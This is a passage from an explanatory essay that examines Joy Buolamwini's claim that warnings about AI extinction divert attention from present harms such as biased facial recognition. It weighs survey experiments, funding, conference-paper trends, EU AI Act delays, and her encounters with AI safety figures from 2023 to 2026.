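The only negative number in the table is from May, when people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look meaningful by chance, so they applied a correction. After the correction, the May result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in June in a larger sample. The only effect in the table that clearly survived the correction is the increase in February. Regardless of what they had read, participants in June considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential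 ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It has much less bearing on Buolamwini's claim, which concerns funding and legislation. A participant can give every danger a high score, but a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first. The experiments also measured reactions to one short reading. By 2024 participants had lived through a year of extinction stories, which may already have affected even the control group. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

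### Money and research

Buolamwini's own evidence on funding is that Anthropic, which she calls an AI safety company, raised more than $700 million in under eighteen months. She asks what similar resources could do to address existing harms. This comparison doesn't show that money was diverted from work on those harms. Anthropic builds and sells AI models, and investors who hoped for a return from it would probably not have paid for audits of tenant-screening software instead.

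Charitable money is a fairer comparison. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, concedes that longtermism means directing resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. This supports the premise that how people rank problems affects where they give. But if a donor switches from mosquito nets to AI safety, people at risk of malaria lose out, while work on algorithmic bias loses no funding.

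Buolamwini's own organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, did not obviously suffer from the extinction warnings of spring 2023. The Ford Foundation granted it $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. This one case can't show whether the warnings drew attention from present harms, since interest in every aspect of AI was growing and the League might have received more without them.

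Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). AI ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and papers focused on race from 17 to 69. The overall share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% each year, which suggests that safety research did not displace ethics research overall. However, at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

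Fear of extinction probably did not cause this. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt with topics such as deception, dangerous capabilities or keeping control of AI. But only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. Part of the gap exists because Silva and Oduro's definitions put most work on racial bias under ethics, as they acknowledge. Still, the figures weaken the hope that money for safety research will also help the excoded.

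### Lawmakers and the EU AI Act

Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police face recognition in 2019 and did not get one, though extinction was barely on its agenda at the time. Talk of extinction therefore can't be the whole reason Congress neglected present harms.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at what politicians did once extinction was in the news. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral, but the examples are easy to check. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Buolamwini welcomed it as comprehensive. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported",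 though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. Their examples also treat present harms as one category, although a law against deepfakes does not help a man whom police arrest because of a false facial recognition match.

The European Union's AI Act is a better test because it covers both sides of the dispute. It bans certain practices, including live face recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term broad enough to include loss of control. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the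 kind behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The new chapter must have taken up negotiators' time, but it did not replace the rules on present harms.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as the law firm CMS notes. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed many of them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The business federation FEDIL lists biometrics among the postponed categories. The rules for the largest models will therefore have been in force for 28 months, instead of the planned twelve, before the main safeguards for hiring software apply. At first sight, this is what one would expect if the diversion argument were right.

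The reasons given for the delay don't support the idea that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, since none of them involve extinction. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, technical standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls that the political language was about "simplification", "burden reduction" and Europe's competitiveness. The rules for large models stayed in place because they already applied, as did the existing bans, the law firm Steptoe points out.

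The official reasons may be incomplete. Work on large models could have diverted staff who would otherwise have prepared the high-risk rules, but neither explanation suggests that it did. The same amendment also strengthened some protections against present harms. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it let more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect bias, which makes algorithmic audits easier. Concern about cost and readiness would probably have caused the postponement even if nobody had been talking about extinction.

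## Her dealings with the AI safety community, 2023 to 2026

In the diversion argument, people who warn about extinction are rivals for money and attention. Many of them belong to the AI safety community, the researchers and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic failure or loss of control of advanced AI. Buolamwini had little to do with them in 2019, but from 2023 she met some of them in public. These dealings are a better guide to her position than a single chapter of her book.

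### What would count as a change of position

The clearest sign of a change would be Buolamwini saying that losing control of advanced AI is a serious possibility. Other signs would be her joining a public statement on extinction or superintelligence, running a joint project with a safety organisation, or no longer arguing that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms.

Some of these would mean more than others. The significance of a signature depends on the statement's wording. Joint work may show only that two groups want the same law. She may leave the diversion argument out of an interview because nobody raised the subject. Her topics can also change while her views stay the same. For example, she said more about chatbots after 2022 because far more people were using them.

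In October 2023, Buolamwini wrote in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her book, that she did not believe AI systems "by themselves" pose an existential risk.

### The roundtable with President Biden

On 20 June 2023 President Biden met privately with a small group of AI experts in San Francisco. Three weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Biden's guests included Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which had repeatedly warned of an AI catastrophe that spring, and Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy.

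Buolamwini described the meeting later that week in Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*. She said she was hopeful because the conversation had started with people AI had affected, not just with what AI can do. Her main example was Robert Williams, who had a cold slab to sleep on and a filthy tap for water after his false arrest. She also mentioned hiring software that automated sexist practices and patients who lost life-saving care because of inaccurate algorithms.

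The enthusiasm at the table for AI in education worried her. The companies whose models schools were adopting did not disclose their training data, and the workers who labelled the toxic parts of it had described traumatic work for one or two dollars an hour. She concluded that "we need a start-over", but added that she did not oppose beneficial uses, such as medical breakthroughs.

Extinction did not come up in the interview, so it reveals little about her view of superintelligence, but it does show what she chose to raise with a president at the height of the extinction headlines. Her requests had the same focus a few months later in TIME's profile *Joy Buolamwini* (2023). She wanted Congress to pass a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology, and the government to put into practice the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles with no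 legal force. Her example was Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant, and who went to hospital with contractions and dehydration after her release.

### Her criticism of generative AI

In 2023 the public was talking about AI mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Buolamwini objects first to the data used to train it. MIT Technology Review's *Joy Buolamwini* (2023), an interview from the week her book came out, describes her concern about foundation models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and many other products. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet material, including copyrighted work and personal information. She called this "data colonialism", with a "full disregard for consent". She expected companies to take her own book, poems, voice and doctoral dissertation too, and promised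 to speak up if she found that they had.

She also told MIT Technology Review that "we're giving so many companies a free pass". She said people applaud the innovation and look away from the harms. She saw a risk that technology companies would write their own rules, which she considered the same mistake that had let biased technology spread before.

The complaint about consent is different from the one in her audits. An audit finds mistakes in a system's behavior, which the company can correct. But if the developer took the training data without permission, improving the model doesn't fix that. Developers answer that training on public text is much like reading it, and that nobody could ask millions of authors for permission. Courts may accept the first argument, but a use can be lawful without the author's consent. The second is true of today's methods, but Buolamwini would presumably call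 that a reason to change them.

Two years later she extended the argument to the whole supply chain. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in Nairobi in 2025, she compared AI to blood diamonds and spoke of "blood AI". She argued that AI's raw material comes from regions the industry regards as mere consumers, and that poorly paid content moderators in Kenya review some of the most disturbing data. She also calls generative AI "regurgitative", since it gives back what it took from people, and fears that it will put some of them off making art. She wants companies to repair the damage when a system hurts someone, not merely apologise. The Algorithmic Justice League runs a platform where people can report such harms, and the analysts who read the reports rarely stay more than about a year because the material is so distressing.

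Her remedy is fairly close to what some people in the safety community propose. In her book she calls the choice to stop "a viable and necessary option". When IEEE Spectrum asked whether she would like to see a reversal on popular generative AI tools, she replied that Facebook had deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement, which showed that scrutiny could bring change. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 was also based on the assumption that companies can stop. But the letter was about systems more powerful than any yet built, whereas Buolamwini objects to existing systems of any power if their makers took the data without consent.

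### The Center for Humane Technology podcast

Four months after the roundtable, Buolamwini appeared on the podcast of Harris's organisation. Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin had signed the pause letter. Their organisation became known for criticising social media, so it is not purely a safety organisation, but by 2023 loss of control over AI was prominent among its warnings.

The Center for Humane Technology released *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* on 26 October 2023. According to the Center's summary, Buolamwini argued that the most urgent risks from AI were algorithmic bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies. Raskin also mentioned superintelligence, saying that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected it in four years. The Center published a correction because Altman's prediction was ten years.

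According to the summary, she also challenges the assumptions of technology leaders who call for "alignment", which means making AI pursue what people intend. Her own cases suggest one reason for doubt, which is that alignment in this sense protects whoever gives the instructions. If an insurer wants to pay for less care, a program that helps it do so is working as the insurer intends, but the patient is still excoded.

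Many alignment researchers accept the point. They separate the technical problem of getting an AI system to follow anyone's intentions from the political problem of whose intentions it should follow. Someone who fears loss of control would add that the technical problem matters to Buolamwini too, because a system that nobody can control can't be made to respect patients' rights. She could reply that companies that talk mostly about the technical problem keep the political decision for themselves, and concentrated corporate power was on her list of urgent risks. People who worry about extinction often worry about such concentration too. Still, this was one guest appearance rather than a joint project, and the priorities she gave were the ones in her book.

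### The event with Sam Altman

On 7 November 2023, a week after the book's publication, Buolamwini appeared with Altman in San Francisco. The Commonwealth Club's *Joy Buolamwini and Sam Altman* (2023) lists Deepa Seetharaman of the *Wall Street Journal* as moderator. Altman was building the technology and had signed the extinction statement in May, publicly endorsing the concern Buolamwini rejected.

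A viewer's notes on LinkedIn, *Unmasking the Future of AI with Dr. Joy Buolamwini and Sam Altman*, report that Buolamwini wanted people to deal with AI's current harms rather than hypothetical existential risks. According to the notes, her examples were the misdiagnosis of people of colour and the wrongful imprisonment of poor people and minorities, mostly Black men. The notes include no reply from Altman on this point, but they do attribute to him, a signatory of the extinction statement, the remark that AI is a tool and not a creature. One viewer's notes are a weak source, though these match what Buolamwini had just published.

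The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023) reports that both speakers were also worried about the 2024 US election. Altman feared that the new models could persuade voters one by one, and Buolamwini feared deepfakes, pointing to false material about the war between Israel and Hamas. Both wanted government regulation, and Altman said that OpenAI had called for it "first and loudest out of any company".

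Altman and Buolamwini disagreed more about whom to trust. Altman thought it was up to companies like his to gather the views of people from every country and class. Buolamwini accepted that companies had a role but wanted governments to step in, because "their interest should be the public interest". She also wanted companies to face consequences for their mistakes. Her example was a translation that labels someone a terrorist when they post about their faith. She was apparently referring to Instagram, which had done this to some Palestinian users the month before.

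A student in the audience, Emily Tianshi, complained that Altman talked as if he had no direct control over the harms he worried about. Buolamwini puts a similar challenge to AI companies in her book. Neither account suggests that the speakers moved closer on extinction that evening. Buolamwini kept to the same position the next month on WIRED's panel with Margaret Mitchell, and again in her emailed answer to IEEE Spectrum, printed in January 2024.

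### Airport face scans and state AI laws

Much of Buolamwini's campaigning since 2023 has been about facial recognition at airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was testing it at 25 US airports when she spoke to Democracy Now! in June 2023. Travellers could decline, and the Algorithmic Justice League asked them to report whether anyone had sought their consent and what happened if they refused. She told TIME that hundreds answered, and that many said they had not known they could opt out or had felt shamed when they tried.

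She wanted the government to halt the TSA's face-scanning programme. She said the agency's published plans went from a pilot to a requirement and raised the possibility of sharing face data with other agencies. She calls the time saved at the checkpoint a "convenient shackle", because a traveller in a hurry gives up valuable data to save a few seconds or minutes.

Buolamwini returned to the subject in 2025 on Design Matters, Debbie Millman's interview podcast, before an audience at the WBUR Festival in Boston. The programme's introduction lists her career and airport facial recognition as topics, but not extinction. She repeated that passengers have the right to opt out and urged them to use it, since otherwise officials can claim that people want the scans. TED Tech, which re-released the interview that December, quoted her as saying that the checkpoints are "just one line of code from being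 mass surveillance". PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026) is a July 2026 repost of the same conversation, so it isn't evidence of what she thought in 2026.

"One line of code" is an exaggeration. A checkpoint camera compares a passenger's face with the photo on their identity document, while mass surveillance would need a large database to search and many more cameras. But installing the equipment and getting people used to it is the expensive and visible step, and its purpose can later be changed quietly. Like her case for banning autonomous weapons, this argument is about what a system might become.

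The interview also dealt with the danger that federal law would override state AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no general AI law, so Americans relied mostly on state laws for protection against the harms Buolamwini describes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this provision. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

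Groups that work on catastrophic risk fought the halt too. The Future of Life Institute opposed it, as did Encode, a youth-led organisation that had campaigned for California's bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued against it in the *New York Times*. They had their own reason, because a halt would also have blocked state laws on the most powerful models. A single vote protected both kinds of law, so for once the two sides were not competing for lawmakers' attention. Opposing the same measure doesn't make them partners, and it isn't evidence of whether Buolamwini had come to share the others' fears.

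### The open letters

Buolamwini could have taken a formal position by signing any of three public appeals, though her signature would have meant something different on each. The pause letter of March 2023 warned about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. The extinction statement of May 2023 ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so nobody who thought the risk negligible could sensibly sign it.

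The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its list of concerns included the loss of civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction. Buolamwini could have signed it without changing her views, since she already thinks too few people decide what gets built.

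TIME's profile, published after both 2023 appeals, mentions neither. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026) describes her recent work and mentions none of the three. Short profiles leave out a great deal, so these omissions don't establish that she didn't sign. Even if she didn't sign, that would not prove she disagreed, because people decline to sign letters for many reasons, including dislike of the organisers or the other signatories.

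### Statements from 2025 and 2026

As a fellow of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Buolamwini spent much of 2025 taking *Coded Bias*, the 2020 documentary about her work, to audiences on six continents. The fellowship does not indicate that she had joined the safety community, because the institute is separate from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre for research on existential risk that Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024.

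In the Nairobi podcast, her concerns about the future were surveillance and the environment. She thought that AI strategies around the world neglected the energy and water that data centres take from local people, and that African countries could lead by finding less wasteful methods. She praised the EU's ban on live facial recognition but warned that lobbyists had weakened it with exceptions for suspected criminals and missing children. She asked who would be labelled a suspect and which missing children the police would look for.

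During the tour she also said that the future of AI should not be up to "a few tech companies, or few governments, or few armies". Many people in AI safety would agree, but for Buolamwini this is an argument about democracy, and it holds whether or not AI could escape human control.

At the tour's online finale in February 2026, the Algorithmic Justice League gave an award to Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell died in 2024 after becoming attached to a companion chatbot. The Center for Humane Technology had advised on Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot's maker. The award shows Buolamwini's work extending from facial recognition to chatbots, and it gave her and the Center a common cause. But it still fits her earlier priorities, because it concerns a death that has already happened.

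Her most recent statement directly on the question is from 16 April 2026, in *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System* (Bovell, 2026), an episode of the futurist Sinéad Bovell's podcast. The episode has a 74-second segment called "Existential Risk vs. Systemic Harm". The next four and a half minutes cover what Buolamwini means when she says that AI could "kill us slowly", which Bovell's description contrasts with "one dramatic event". The segment titles are the host's and do not show whether Buolamwini still thinks that talk of extinction diverts resources. But she was still using "kill us slowly", a phrase from her 2023 book, two and a half years later to explain which danger concerned her.

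### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on Gender Shades, has criticized the safety community much more harshly than Buolamwini has, though people often group the two together. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Gebru, Mitchell and two other researchers replied by publicly accusing it of spreading fear and hype while ignoring harms that companies were already causing. Buolamwini was not one of the four. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru argued that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a group of ideologies, including longtermism and effective altruism, with roots in eugenics.

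Gebru was still attacking AI hype in August 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she said that the internet, from which AI systems learn, "represents hegemonic views", and cited Wikipedia as overwhelmingly Western and male. Buolamwini would probably agree about the data, but her book was less hostile to effective altruism than Gebru was, as she had once been drawn to the movement herself. Buolamwini had also spoken with Altman and with the Center for Humane Technology within two weeks of each other.
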